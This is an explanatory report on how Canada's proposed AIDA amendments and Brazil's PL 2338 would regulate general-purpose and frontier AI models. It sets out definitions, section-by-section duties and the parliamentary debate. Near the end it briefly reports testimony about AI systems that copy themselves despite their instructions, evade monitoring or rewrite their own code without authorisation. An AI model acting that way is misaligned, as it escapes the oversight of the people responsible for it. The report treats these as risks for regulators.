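# How AI bills in Canada, Brazil and Latin America treat general-purpose and frontier models

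## Background: the bills, the models and how to tell whether a law binds a developer

Canada and Brazil have drafted the most developed general AI bills in the Americas outside the United States, and several other Latin American countries have laws or drafts. Neither the Canadian nor the Brazilian bill is in force. Both attach most of their duties to particular uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a loan or a job. Their drafters wrote the main rules for general-purpose systems after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and made such systems familiar. Most of the companies that train the most capable models are in the United States and China. Whether the rules bind them depends on wording that is easy to misread, starting with the difference between a model and a system.

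### Models and systems

A model is a trained network, made up of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. An AI system is a product or service that contains one or more models. It also has an interface, standing instructions, filters, and often a connection to a search engine or a database. ChatGPT, for example, is a system, and the models inside it have their own names and are replaced by OpenAI from time to time. Different companies can build thousands of systems with the same model, and a fault in that model can affect all of them.

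Several overlapping terms recur in the bills and in the debate about them. A "general-purpose" system can do many kinds of task, including ones for which nobody designed it. A "generative" system produces text, images, sound, video or computer code. Some systems are both, but a program that only composes music is generative without being general-purpose. Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021 for a model that its makers train on broad data and that others then adapt to many tasks. In practice, it means much the same as "general-purpose model", but emphasizes what others build on the model.

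A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023. It is still a general-purpose model but is no longer a frontier one. This makes the term awkward for a statute, which may stay in force for decades, so a law that singles out frontier models needs a test that somebody can update. If drafters write "general-purpose" instead, the law will also cover a great many small and old models, and they will probably keep the duties light for that reason.

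### From a laboratory to a bank in São Paulo

In an ordinary hypothetical case, a laboratory in California trains a general-purpose model. It gathers text and other data, runs the training on many thousands of chips for weeks or months, trains the model further to follow instructions, and tests it. It keeps the parameters on its own servers and sells access through an online interface (an API) that lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive answers.

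A software firm buys that access and builds a credit tool. The firm writes the model's instructions for reading a loan application, connects the tool to income records and payment histories, and decides the form of the answer, perhaps a score with a short explanation. The firm has never seen the model's parameters and knows little about its training data. A bank in São Paulo licenses the tool, runs its applicants through it, and refuses loans to those who score below a threshold the bank sets. The applicant deals only with the bank, and the laboratory may not know that the bank exists.

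| Link in the chain | What it controls | Under a law on uses | Under a law on model developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Training data, parameters, tests on the model, access to it | Usually no duty merely for training the model; perhaps a duty to supply information | The main duties |
| Software firm | Instructions, data connections, form of the output | Duties as developer of a credit system | Usually none, unless it alters the model substantially |
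| Bank | The cut-off score, the final decision, contact with the applicant | Duties as deployer | None |

A law on uses applies to the loan decision. If it lists credit assessment as a sensitive purpose, the bank must, for example, explain a refusal or let a person review it. The bank is the deployer, meaning the company that uses an AI system in its own activity. The software firm may have to test the tool for discrimination and document how it works. A law on model developers would place duties on the laboratory months earlier, before anyone has thought of the credit tool, and those duties would apply even if no bank ever bought it.

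A "developer" is a person or company that builds a model or a system and offers it to others or under its own name. Both the laboratory that built the model and the software firm that built the credit tool are therefore developers. A bill can place heavy duties on "developers of high-risk systems" and still place none on the laboratory.

Suppose that someone uses the same model, through the same interface, to plan an attack on an electricity company's computers. No bank or credit tool is involved, and the purpose is not on any list of sensitive uses. Criminal law already covers the attacker. The laboratory is the only company that could have tested the model for this ability beforehand, or that could notice the misuse and cut off the account, but a law on uses gives it no reason to do either. Conversely, a law on model developers would do little for an applicant refused because the bank set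 its cut-off carelessly.

Real chains are more complicated. The laboratory may sell its own chatbot to the public. It is then the developer of a system as well as a model, so a law that covers only systems can apply to it through that product. The software firm may train the model further on its own data, which makes it arguable which of the two developed the resulting model. Or the laboratory may publish the model's parameters. Anyone can then download and run this open-weight model, and the laboratory can neither see how they use it nor take it back.

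### The two main bills

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as Part 3 of Bill C-27, which would also have replaced the country's privacy law for businesses. In late 2023 the responsible minister proposed amendments that included duties for general-purpose systems. AIDA never became law because a House of Commons committee was still considering the bill when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, which ended the session and all unfinished government bills.

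Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 (PL 2338), which Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced in May 2023, is still pending. The official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), shows that the Senate passed a substitute replacing the entire text on 10 December 2024, with four senators recording their opposition, and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, on 17 March 2025. Commentary from 2023 therefore describes a different text from the one the deputies received.

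The bill was still before the Chamber in November 2026. On 9 June, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, had ruled out a vote that week. The rapporteur, deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished his report, and Motta also wanted to talk to the Senate first, according to Lins (2026) in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. Any changes the deputies make go back to the Senate. By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October the Senate's news service, Senado Notícias, counted 37 other proposals attached to the bill in *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

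Ribeiro's views are relevant to how the Chamber may change the text. At a conference in Brasília on 11 November, he argued that ordinary legislation cannot keep pace with the technology and that governance needs flexible mechanisms for frequent updates (Borges, 2026, *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro*). That could mean a shorter statute that leaves more to regulators, though he did not propose wording at the conference. A more hostile article by Lourenço (2026), *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs*, described him on 27 November as the AI bill's rapporteur and a supporter of looser obligations for the industry. The "Big Techs bill" in that headline is a separate proposal on competition in digital markets.

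### Six questions to put to any bill

A bill's statement of scope does not settle whether it binds the laboratory in the example. OECD's *Bill No. 2338 of 2023* (2026), an entry in the policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, summarises PL 2338 as covering the "development, implementation, and use" of AI systems. Training a model is plainly part of development in the everyday sense, but the duties come from other articles, each of which applies to particular parties under particular conditions. Six questions help identify those parties and conditions. They need to be answered together, because a bill that names model developers but applies only to systems for assessing credit imposes no duties on the laboratory.

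1. Does it name developers of models? The place to look is the list of definitions, and then the grammatical subject of each duty. The definitions in Pacheco's original text, *PL 2338/2023* (2023), begin with the "AI system", a computational system with some degree of autonomy. A laboratory that only rents out a model could argue under a definition of that kind that it supplies a component, and that the system is its customer's. A regulator could answer that a model on a server, ready to take requests, is already a computational system. A drafter can avoid the dispute by defining the model separately and saying who answers for it. It also helps to say what happens when a customer trains the model further.

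2. What brings its duties into play? Most general AI bills use the purpose to which someone puts the system. Brasil de Fato (2024), reporting the Senate's vote, described a scheme of this family: PL 2338 sorts systems into levels of risk according to their effect on human life and fundamental rights, and each level has its own rules. The alternatives are capability, computation and market size. Capability is closest to what people fear, for instance whether a model can help an amateur make a weapon, but it takes expert testing to establish and the tests age quickly. A compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which the duties apply, is easier to check. For the common designs, engineers estimate training computation as about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15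 trillion tokens comes to 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is a little below the 10^25 at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model needs its strictest rules. The weakness is that better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so a fixed number slowly stops marking what it was meant to mark. Market size, in users or revenue, is easy to count, and misses a small company with a dangerous model.

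3. What must be done before release? The possible duties run from keeping technical documents, through testing and a written risk assessment, to waiting for a licence. It matters a good deal who does the judging. Under PL 2338 the developer or deployer carries out a preliminary assessment, its own classification of the system's risk, which costs less than outside approval but depends on the candour of the company and on a regulator able to check its work. It matters too what counts as release. For an open-weight model, publication is the last moment at which a test can change anything. With a model behind an online interface the laboratory can still correct faults later. And a laboratory may use a model inside the company for months before it sells access, a period that a law on placing products on the market would probably not touch.

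4. Which harms count? The definition of harm determines what a developer has to test for. If it extends to discrimination, loss of privacy and economic loss to a person, then a laboratory that has tested for those has done its duty, even if it never tried to find out whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. Catastrophic risk, the risk of mass death or comparable damage, includes weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of human control of an AI. Ribeiro has raised the last of these himself: in Borges's report he cited the worry of AI company leaders, including in the United States, about losing control. Broad language elsewhere in a bill is a poor substitute for a definition. The original PL 2338 had among its principles the prevention of "systemic risks" from intended and unintended uses and from unforeseen effects. A principle can guide a court or a regulator in reading the duties.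 It does not by itself oblige anyone to run a test.

5. Does it reach companies abroad? The California laboratory may have no office in Brazil, and its only contract in the chain is with the software firm, which could be in a third country. A law might apply to companies established in Brazil, to those that offer a product there, or to those whose product affects people there. On the narrowest of these tests the bank is caught and the laboratory is not. On the widest, one refused applicant in São Paulo might be enough to bring in the laboratory, which would then owe duties in every country where any customer of a customer does business. Even where a law applies on paper, the authorities need some practical hold over the company, such as local assets, a subsidiary or a representative who can receive an order.

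6. What happens on a breach? A fine with a ceiling in the national currency can be a serious matter for the software firm and a small expense for a laboratory with billions in revenue. A fine set as a share of turnover scales better, provided that the text makes clear whether it means turnover in the country or of the whole group worldwide. Suspension may weigh more than either, since an authority that can order a laboratory to stop serving customers in Brazil threatens the business itself. That works for a model behind an online interface. It does nothing about copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. There is also civil liability, under which the refused applicant sues the bank and the bank tries to recover the money from the software firm, and the software firm from the laboratory, whose standard contract may well exclude the claim.

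## What Canada's proposed amendments would have required of general-purpose systems and models

AIDA had no category for general-purpose systems when the Canadian government introduced it in June 2022. Its main duties applied to "high-impact" systems, a term to be defined in regulations that had not yet been written, so the text did not show whether a chatbot would be covered. According to the Library of Parliament's *Bill C-27*, a summary for legislators, anyone responsible for an AI system would have had to check it against the criteria in those regulations. If the system met them, that person would have had to establish measures against harm and biased output, monitor those measures, publish a description of the system and notify the minister of any material harm. In a speech available on openparliament.ca, a member of the House of Commons complained of tautology and asked when anyone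 would know what the bill meant.

The House sent the bill to its Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU) on 24 April 2023 (Parliament of Canada, *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session*, 2022). François-Philippe Champagne, the minister responsible, appeared before the committee on 26 September and then sent it two letters. The first, dated 3 October, came with his department's outline of planned amendments, which included separate duties for general-purpose systems "like ChatGPT" (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada [ISED], 2023). The second, dated 28 November, came with the full legal wording of the amendments and a guide to them (ISED, 2023). The bill died before the amendments were adopted.

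AIDA is entirely within clause 39 of Bill C-27, and section numbers here refer to AIDA's own sections as the November draft would have rewritten them. The draft left some of the 2022 text unchanged, such as the definitions of harm and biased output. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) merges the old and new wording into one document.

### The definitions

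The November draft defines an AI system as a technological system that uses a model to make inferences and so generates output, such as predictions or decisions. The 2022 definition, which appears in AHBL's *Canada's Proposed Private Sector Artificial Intelligence Legislation Under Bill C-27*, covered only systems that process data related to human activities. The new definition drops that limit and is closer to the OECD's.

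The amendments would have defined a general-purpose system as an AI system that its developer designed for use "in many fields and for many purposes and activities", or designed so that others could adapt it for such use. The fields and purposes include ones "not contemplated during the system's development". This definition plainly covers ChatGPT. Because it includes systems designed for adaptation, it also covers a system that a laboratory sells mainly for other companies to build into their products.

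Whether a system is general-purpose depends on what it was designed to do, which can differ from what it can do. An airline's booking assistant does not qualify just because it can also write essays. A modest office assistant qualifies if its developer meant it for all kinds of work, even if it does most of them badly. A very capable program that only designs proteins does not qualify. The draft does not define "many", so it is unclear whether a system designed for all the tasks of a law office would qualify.

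The amendments define a machine learning model as "a digital representation of patterns identified in data" through automated processing, using an algorithm designed to recognise or replicate the patterns. This covers the parameters of a large language model, as well as a simple formula that a bank has fitted to its records of past loans. It excludes rules that people write by hand, and the filters, instructions and interface around a model. *Bill C-27 Federal Government Releases Amendments to Canada's Proposed AI Law* (2023), by the law firm Fasken, notes a possible gap, because an AI system needs only "a model", which the draft does not define. If that term is broader than "machine learning model", some models inside AI systems would escape the duties on models.

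For frontier developers, the more important boundary is between the model and the system. As with the definition in Brazil's original bill, a regulator could argue that a model on a server is already a system. The argument is weaker for an open-weight model, because a file of parameters makes no inferences until somebody runs it, and the draft treats the model as something that a system uses. If a court agreed that the file was not a system, a laboratory that only published parameters would not have made a general-purpose system available. The section on models might still apply to the laboratory, but only if it supplied the model for a high-impact system.

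The draft also replaced the missing definition of "high-impact". A system is high-impact if at least one of its intended uses may reasonably fall within a class in a schedule to the Act. The schedule has seven classes:

1. decisions about employment, from recruitment to dismissal
2. decisions about whether to provide a service to an individual, of what type, at what cost and in what order of priority
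3. biometric identification without consent, and biometric assessment of behaviour or state of mind
4. moderation and ranking of content on online platforms
5. health care and emergency services, except for uses as a medical device
6. decisions by courts and administrative bodies about a party before them
7. assistance to police in law enforcement

The amendments would have let the cabinet add, change or delete classes of high-impact systems by regulation (section 36.1). Credit assessment had no class of its own but probably belonged in the second. Under section 5(2), a system could be both general-purpose and high-impact, and both sets of duties would then have applied. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada expected that providers of general-purpose systems would in many cases take steps to prevent high-impact uses.

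### Duties before a general-purpose system's release

The proposed section 7(1) listed nine requirements, in paragraphs (a) to (i). Whoever first made a general-purpose system available, normally its developer, would have had to meet all nine before release.

The November draft would have required the developer to establish measures concerning the data that went into the system (a), assess the adverse impacts that could result from any reasonably foreseeable use (b), and establish measures to assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output from those uses (c). Harm here means harm to an individual, and biased output is, roughly, output that treats someone worse, without justification, on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, such as race or sex. Reasonably foreseeable uses can include ones the developer forbids. If a developer can foresee that some customers will use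 its chatbot to write fraudulent emails, it must assess that use even if its terms prohibit it. In October, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada had planned to make these developers mitigate only biased output, which would have let them ignore risks such as dangerous medical advice. The November draft added harm.

Paragraph (d) requires tests of whether the mitigation measures work. For example, a developer that trains its chatbot to refuse requests for instructions on making explosives must test whether the refusals hold. It does not have to measure how much information about explosives the model contains, unless the regulations on assessment under paragraph (b) require that. Paragraph (d) also sets no pass mark, so a developer could find that the refusals fail one time in five, release the chatbot anyway, and still have carried out the required tests. A regulator would have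 a better argument under paragraph (c), because a measure that fails so often arguably does not mitigate the risk.

Paragraph (e) requires features that let people oversee the system, to the extent that regulations prescribe them, and paragraph (f) requires a plain-language description of the system's capabilities, limitations and risks. Under paragraph (g), the developer of a system that generates text, images, audio or video must make "best efforts" to ensure that members of the public can recognise the output as AI-generated, either unaided or with free, publicly available software. The developer must also take any measures that regulations prescribe for this. One method is a watermark, a pattern in the output that people do not notice but software can detect. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada chose the "best efforts" standard because watermarking was still being developed.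 Computer code is text, as is an email that a person wrote and a chatbot merely corrected, and the duty has no exception for either.

Paragraph (h) adds any other measures that regulations prescribe. Paragraph (i) requires a qualified third party to assess whether the developer has complied with paragraphs (a) to (h). The assessor would have confirmed that the developer had assessed risks properly, but would not have decided whether the system was safe enough to release. This was a substantial addition, since the October outline had no outside assessment. The developer would not have needed a licence or any other government approval, and section 7 does not require it to send the assessor's findings to anyone.

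Section 7(2) would have required the developer to keep records showing that it complied with most of these duties, and records of the data and processes it used to develop the system and to assess its capabilities and limitations. For systems already on the market when the section came into force, such as ChatGPT, the government would have set a later deadline by regulation (section 7(3)).

Section 8 also requires anyone who makes the system available, at any time, to give users the plain-language description, or publish it online if the system is open to the public, and to take any measures that regulations prescribe. A company that resells access to another company's chatbot therefore has to pass on the description, but does not have to repeat the work required by section 7.

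### Duties while the system operates

A separate set of duties applies to the operator of a general-purpose system, meaning the person who "manages the operations" of the system. The draft does not define that phrase. A laboratory that runs its own public chatbot is clearly both developer and operator. But when a software firm builds an assistant on the laboratory's online interface, the firm controls the product and the laboratory runs the servers. Either could claim that the other manages the operations.

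Section 8.2 sets out the operator's duties. If there are reasonable grounds to believe that someone has skipped any of the steps in section 7(1), the operator must ensure those steps are completed and keep the corresponding records. It must also establish its own measures to identify, assess and mitigate risks from the system's use, test those measures, and ensure that people oversee the system. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada said the duties continue because these systems are versatile and users constantly find applications that no developer anticipated.

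Section 8.2(1)(e) applies when an operator has reasonable grounds to suspect that use of the system has led, directly or indirectly, to serious harm, or that the mitigation measures are not effective against the risk of serious harm. The operator must then assess whether the suspicion is correct. If it is, the operator must stop the system until additional or modified measures are in place, report to the AI and Data Commissioner (an official in the minister's department), and notify the Commissioner when the system resumes. The department said the matching duty for high-impact systems also covers near misses, in which only luck or outside intervention prevented serious harm.

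On paper, the duties to stop operating a system and report serious harm are among the most demanding parts of the draft. A chatbot with a hundred million users will sooner or later contribute to serious harm to one of them, at least indirectly, and the operator would then have to switch it off until it had made changes. The draft has no exception for rare cases. In practice, much would depend on the operator's own assessment, because the duties begin only if the operator concludes that a suspicion of serious harm was right. The draft does not define "serious harm", and it leaves any deadline for the report to regulations.

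Under these provisions, a developer that is not the operator has no duty to report incidents. In October, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada intended operators to report serious incidents to both the developer and the Commissioner, but the November draft requires them to report only to the Commissioner. A developer could therefore remain unaware that a fault in its model had caused harm in another company's product, unless the companies' contract required the operator to report it.

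Section 6 would also have required operators of any AI system, general-purpose or not, to ensure that it promptly identifies itself as an AI system to anyone who could foreseeably mistake it for a person. There was a narrow exception for consumer products that carry a written notice.

### Duties of those who supply a model

Section 9 covers whoever first makes a machine learning model available "for incorporation into a high-impact system". Before doing so, the supplier must establish measures concerning the training data, and measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risk of biased output in the high-impact system the model is intended for. It must prepare a model card, a short document about the model, and give it to everyone who receives the model for such use (section 9.1). Regulations would specify the card's contents. The supplier must also keep records and take any other measures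 the regulations prescribe.

These duties are much lighter than those in section 7. The supplier need not assess foreseeable misuse, test its mitigation measures, hire an outside assessor or report incidents, and its risk measures need to address only biased output. In the guide, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada described section 9 as one of several provisions on "harm and biased output", but the paragraph it cited does not contain the word "harm". The supplier of a model for an emergency-room triage system would have had to consider whether the model discriminated against some patients, while the company that built the system would have been responsible for considering whether the model endangered all patients equally.

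Section 9 also leaves out many models. If a laboratory supplies a frontier model to another company for a general chatbot with no high-impact use, the chatbot company has the duties in section 7, but the laboratory has none under section 9. Even if a customer builds a high-impact system, a laboratory that offers its model for any lawful purpose could argue that it did not make the model available "for" that system. Section 14, which lets the Commissioner demand a company's own classification of its product, supports this reading because it refers to a model that "is intended to be incorporated" into a high-impact system.

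The draft fills part of this gap by placing duties on whoever first makes a high-impact system available. Under section 10(1)(f), they must ensure that the model inside the system has the data measures, bias measures and model card that section 9 requires. The department explained that this applies whether or not anyone has separately put the model on the market. A customer that builds such a system on a laboratory's model is therefore responsible for work that often only the laboratory can do. The draft does not require a laboratory outside section 9 to cooperate, so the customer would have to negotiate for the information or choose another model.

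### Accountability frameworks and substantial changes

Section 12 would have required everyone who made a general-purpose or high-impact system available, or managed its operations, to maintain a written accountability framework. The framework would have described who was responsible for what, how the company managed risks and data, and what training its staff received. An operator's framework would also have had to explain how staff were to report serious harm or failing safeguards internally. Under section 13, the Commissioner could have ordered a company to hand over its framework and could have recommended corrections. In October, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada had planned to require a framework from everyone who carried out a regulated activity. The November wording covered only systems, so a company that supplied only models would not have needed one.

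If the Commissioner has reasonable grounds to believe that a company has broken these rules or is likely to, section 15 allows an audit, in which the Commissioner may test the system or model directly. After an audit, the minister can order corrective measures (section 16). The minister can also order someone to stop supplying or operating a general-purpose system that creates a risk of imminent and serious harm (section 17), though this section does not mention models.

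Section 8.1 sets out who is responsible after a substantial change to a general-purpose system. The draft treats the result as a distinct general-purpose system if the change alters the risks, could weaken the mitigation measures or makes the plain-language description inaccurate. The same applies if the change could defeat prescribed measures for identifying output or make other prescribed measures unnecessary. Because this new system has not been made available before, whoever first makes it available must meet all the requirements of section 7(1). The department said it aimed to place responsibility on the party in control of the change.

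The threshold for such a change is low, since the new risks need only be different, not greater. A developer that added web search to its chatbot would probably have to revise the description, and would therefore have a new system that needed a new outside assessment. Some laboratories update their models every few weeks. Regulations might have allowed an abbreviated assessment for small updates, but section 8.1 itself does not provide for one.

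The rule applies only if the changed system is still general-purpose. A firm that turns a general chatbot into a tool for assessing loans has probably created a high-impact system, to which section 10 applies. If the firm turns it into a tool for suggesting recipes, the only duty likely to remain from sections 6 to 12 is to tell users that they are talking to a machine. Section 8.1 has no equivalent for models, so when one company trains another's model further and supplies the result, a court would have to decide whether this is a new model or the old one.

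### Comparison with high-impact systems

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada said the general-purpose duties followed the same principles as those for high-impact systems, and many of the provisions match almost word for word. "None" in the table means that sections 6 to 12 contain no express duty of that kind, though regulations could have added one in most cases.

| Subject | General-purpose system | High-impact system | Model for a high-impact system |
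|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Measures on data used in development, 7(1)(a) | Measures on the data of any model it contains, 10(1)(f) | Measures on training data, 9(1)(a) |
| Assessment of impacts | Any reasonably foreseeable use, 7(1)(b) | Intended use and any other reasonably foreseeable use, 10(1)(a) | Risk of biased output only, 9(1)(b) |
| Mitigation before release | Harm and biased output, 7(1)(c) | Harm and biased output, 10(1)(b) | Biased output only, 9(1)(b) |
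| Tests of mitigation | Before release and in operation, 7(1)(d), 8.2(1)(c) | Before release and in operation, 10(1)(c), 11(1)(c) | None |
| Reliability and robustness | None | System must perform reliably and as intended, even in adverse conditions, 10(1)(e) | None |
| Identifiable output | Best efforts and prescribed measures, 7(1)(g) | None | None |
| Outside assessment before release | Required, 7(1)(i) | None | None |
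| Human oversight | Features and people, 7(1)(e), 8.2(1)(d) | Features and people, 10(1)(d), 11(1)(d) | None |
| Documents for others | Plain-language description, 7(1)(f), 8(1)(a) | Manual for operators, 10(1)(h), 10.1; public description, 11(1)(f) | Model card, 9(1)(c), 9.1 |
| Feedback from users | None | Operator must provide a way to give it, 11(1)(e) | None |
| Serious harm | Assess, stop and report, 8.2(1)(e) | Assess, stop and report, 11(1)(g) | None |
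| Records | 7(2), 8.2(1)(g) | 10(2), 11(1)(i) | 9(2) |
| Accountability framework | 12(1) | 12(3) | None |
| Substantial change | Counts as a new system, 8.1 | Counts as a new system, 10.2 | No provision |

Because of the outside assessment, a general chatbot would have faced a stricter process before release than a system that helps a court decide a case. Only the high-impact duties, however, included a standard for how well the product has to work. A general-purpose developer would have had to take precautions and describe its system's limitations, but section 7 would not have required the system to be reliable. That omission may be realistic for a product that people can ask to do anything.

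### One chatbot, from training to fine-tuning

Suppose a laboratory in California trains a new model for a public chatbot, and its Canadian business counts as international or interprovincial trade, the only kind AIDA covers.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada stated that companies would not have to demonstrate compliance during research and development, so a laboratory would have had nothing to submit while training a model. But section 7 would have required data measures and records of the development process to be in place by the day of release. The laboratory could hardly have reconstructed these afterwards, so it would have had to plan for them from the start.

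The laboratory's engineers then use the model inside the company for three months. The duties before release are not yet due, because the laboratory has not made the model available to anyone else. But section 5.1 also covers managing the operations of systems "used in the course of" international or interprovincial trade, and a regulator could argue that this includes a model that writes the company's commercial software. The laboratory would then be an operator under section 8.2 and would know that nobody had completed the steps in section 7, so it would have to complete them before it sold anything. The department's assurance about research and development suggests otherwise, and the draft does not settle the question.

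The proposed amendments would have required a laboratory to assess a chatbot's foreseeable uses before releasing it to the public, including requests for medical advice, help with fraud and intimate conversation with teenagers. The laboratory would also have had to establish and test safeguards, work on a watermark, hire an outside assessor and write a description of the chatbot to publish on the day of release. From then on, it would also have been the chatbot's operator. If a user came to serious harm after following the chatbot's advice, the laboratory would have had to investigate and, if it confirmed the connection, stop the chatbot until it had improved the safeguards.

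A software firm in Toronto now buys access through the online interface and fine-tunes the model, training it further on the firm's own data, thousands of conversations between office workers and their support staff. The firm sells the result to other businesses as an assistant for any office task, so it is still a general-purpose system. Fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, so the safeguards could be less effective than before, and section 8.1 makes the assistant a distinct system. The firm is the first to make it available, so it has to meet all nine paragraphs of section 7(1).

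The firm can do some of this itself, such as testing refusals and writing a new description. But the measures under paragraph (a) concern the data used to develop the system, and most of that data is the laboratory's. Unless regulations add something, section 8 entitles the firm only to the plain-language description, so it would need a contract that gives it or its assessor access to the laboratory's records. The laboratory keeps its duties for the original chatbot. It may also have an operator's duties for the assistant, which runs on its servers, depending on how the undefined phrase about managing operations is interpreted.

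If the firm had instead fine-tuned the model into a credit tool, section 10 would have required it to ensure that the tool was reliable and that the underlying model had a model card and bias measures. The laboratory would have had to prepare the model card and bias measures under section 9 only if it had supplied the model for high-impact use. If the model had been open-weight, the laboratory might have had no duties at all, and the Toronto firm could have been the first company in the chain to which section 7 applied.

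### No threshold for capability or compute

The draft contains no threshold for computation, capability, number of users or revenue, so the same statutory duties apply to a small general-purpose system and a frontier one. Training a model with one billion parameters on one trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^21 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. A frontier model might take 6 × 10^26, a hundred thousand times as many. A two-person company offering a general chatbot built on the small model would need the same kinds of risk assessment, tests, records and outside assessor as the laboratory with the frontier model.

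In practice, developers of more capable systems would have more work, because those systems have more foreseeable uses, including more dangerous ones, and so more risks to assess and mitigate. Section 12(6) would require each company's accountability framework to account for the size of its business and the risks of its system. Section 33(3) would require the Commissioner to consider the nature and size of businesses when enforcing the Act. These provisions would adjust how thorough a company has to be, but would not exempt small developers or add any duty for large ones. Sookman (2023) objected in *Analyzing AIDA 2.0* that AIDA would regulate some general-purpose systems that the regimes proposed in the EU and the United States did not cover, and would treat others much more onerously than the EU.

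Section 37.1 would have let later regulations treat "different categories of artificial intelligence systems" differently, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada intended this to include distinct types of general-purpose system. The Canadian Bankers Association pointed out that the draft did not explain what a category was. Computation could presumably have been one basis. Section 7(1)(h) would have let the cabinet prescribe further measures, so it might, for example, have required tests of whether a system could help with weapons if its model took more than 10^26 operations to train. The cabinet would have had less freedom to relieve small developers, because some duties in section 7 would have applied without any regulation, including testing the mitigation measures, describing capabilities and limitations, and making best efforts to identify output.

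The reliance on regulations also makes it hard to judge how strict the regime would have been. The data measures, the impact assessment, the mitigation measures, the oversight features and the outside assessor's qualifications all depend on rules that the government never wrote. Under this text, a government could have set demanding rules for frontier developers or accepted a short checklist from them, without asking Parliament to amend the law.

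## How Canada's general-purpose rules were contested, and what has followed

Industry and civil society both found the 2022 version of AIDA too vague, according to The Logic, and the government wrote the amendments partly in response. Some witnesses then told INDU that the amended bill's general-purpose duties were too weak for the most capable systems, while the large AI companies said the duties covered too much. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada had explained its reasons for the amendments in its November 2023 guide, before most of this testimony.

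### Late wording and weak consultation

INDU received the full wording of the general-purpose duties 17 months after the government introduced the bill and seven months after the House sent it to the committee. By then the hearings were about half over, and many witnesses had already spoken on AIDA, including Sookman, who doubted that the committee could study such large changes in the time left. AIGS Canada, an AI safety advocacy group, could only promise in *AIGS submits comprehensive Bill C-27 recommendations* to propose wording later, because the minister had not yet published his own.

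Ana Brandusescu, an AI governance researcher, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (2023) that there had been no demonstrable public consultation on AIDA and that the department had largely left out civil society and labour groups. A witness from the Centre for Digital Rights, an advocacy group, asked the committee to cut AIDA out of Bill C-27 and start again with a public consultation (openparliament.ca). OpenMedia's *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package* quotes the Assembly of First Nations, which objected that Canada had held no nation-to-nation consultation. In the committee's *Evidence, Number 109* (2024), representatives of Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta and Microsoft also all say that nobody consulted them before the bill was introduced.

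The minister's letter presented the amendments as a response to stakeholder feedback. Rick Perkins, a Conservative member of the committee, said the minister claimed 300 meetings since the bill's introduction, most of them with academics and think tanks. Those meetings may well have shaped the amendments, but the dates support the critics, because few people could comment on the wording before the hearings were well under way.

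Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded the Mila research institute in Montreal, opposed starting again. He told the committee that an imperfect law that regulators could adapt was better than none (the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 108* (2024)). Perkins answered that Parliament takes five to ten years to return to a subject, so any mistakes would last a long time.

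### Stronger rules for the most capable systems

Bengio supported the general-purpose category. Perkins asked on 5 February 2024 whether it was too broad, and Bengio said no, because these systems could be the most dangerous if misused. He said closer oversight would also encourage developers to build specialised systems, which know less and are less dangerous.

Bengio objected mainly that enforcement would begin only about two years after adoption, once the government had consulted and written its regulations. He proposed a registry, starting at once, in which developers of systems above a certain level of capability would report their safety measures and assessments to the government. A regulator would use the reports to write requirements for later permits. He also wanted developers to demonstrate a system's safety before they finished training it. The draft had no registry, most of its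 general-purpose duties did depend on unwritten regulations, and section 7 applied only when somebody first made a system available. This last limit matched the department's assurance about research and development.

Bengio suggested a registry threshold of 10^26 operations, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. (The transcript gives "1026 operations per second", but the order's figure is for the total operations used in training.) A regulator could then adjust the number as the science changed. The draft would have allowed regulations to set such a threshold but would not have required it.

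His request to list national security risks and societal threats among the high-impact classes would have been harder to fit into the draft. His examples were systems that bad actors could easily repurpose to design weapons, and systems that could copy themselves despite their instructions. Cabinet could have added a class under section 36.1, but the classes describe uses, and a system is high-impact only if one of its *intended* uses may fall within a class. Because no laboratory intends its chatbot to be used for designing weapons, a new class would have missed most of the systems he had in mind unless Parliament also changed the definition.

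At a hearing in March 2026, a witness recalled pressing the House of Commons industry committee (INDU) on a similar point two years earlier. In the House transcript, the witness describes certain capabilities as an unacceptable risk, including a system's ability to evade monitoring or rewrite its own code without authorisation. The draft did not prohibit any capability.

Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at McGill University, objected that the definition of harm in section 5(1) covered only harm to individuals, and wanted it to include harm to groups and to democracy. A committee member recalled that Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto had made a related point about risks to whole systems such as financial markets (openparliament.ca). The amendments didn't change the definition, so both criticisms of the text still held. However, section 7(1)(b) would have required developers to assess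 "adverse impacts", a phrase that section 36.1 also uses for effects on the economy and on society. A regulator could therefore have argued that a developer had to assess the damage its system might do to an election. The duty to mitigate in section 7(1)(c) would still have covered only harm to individuals and biased output.

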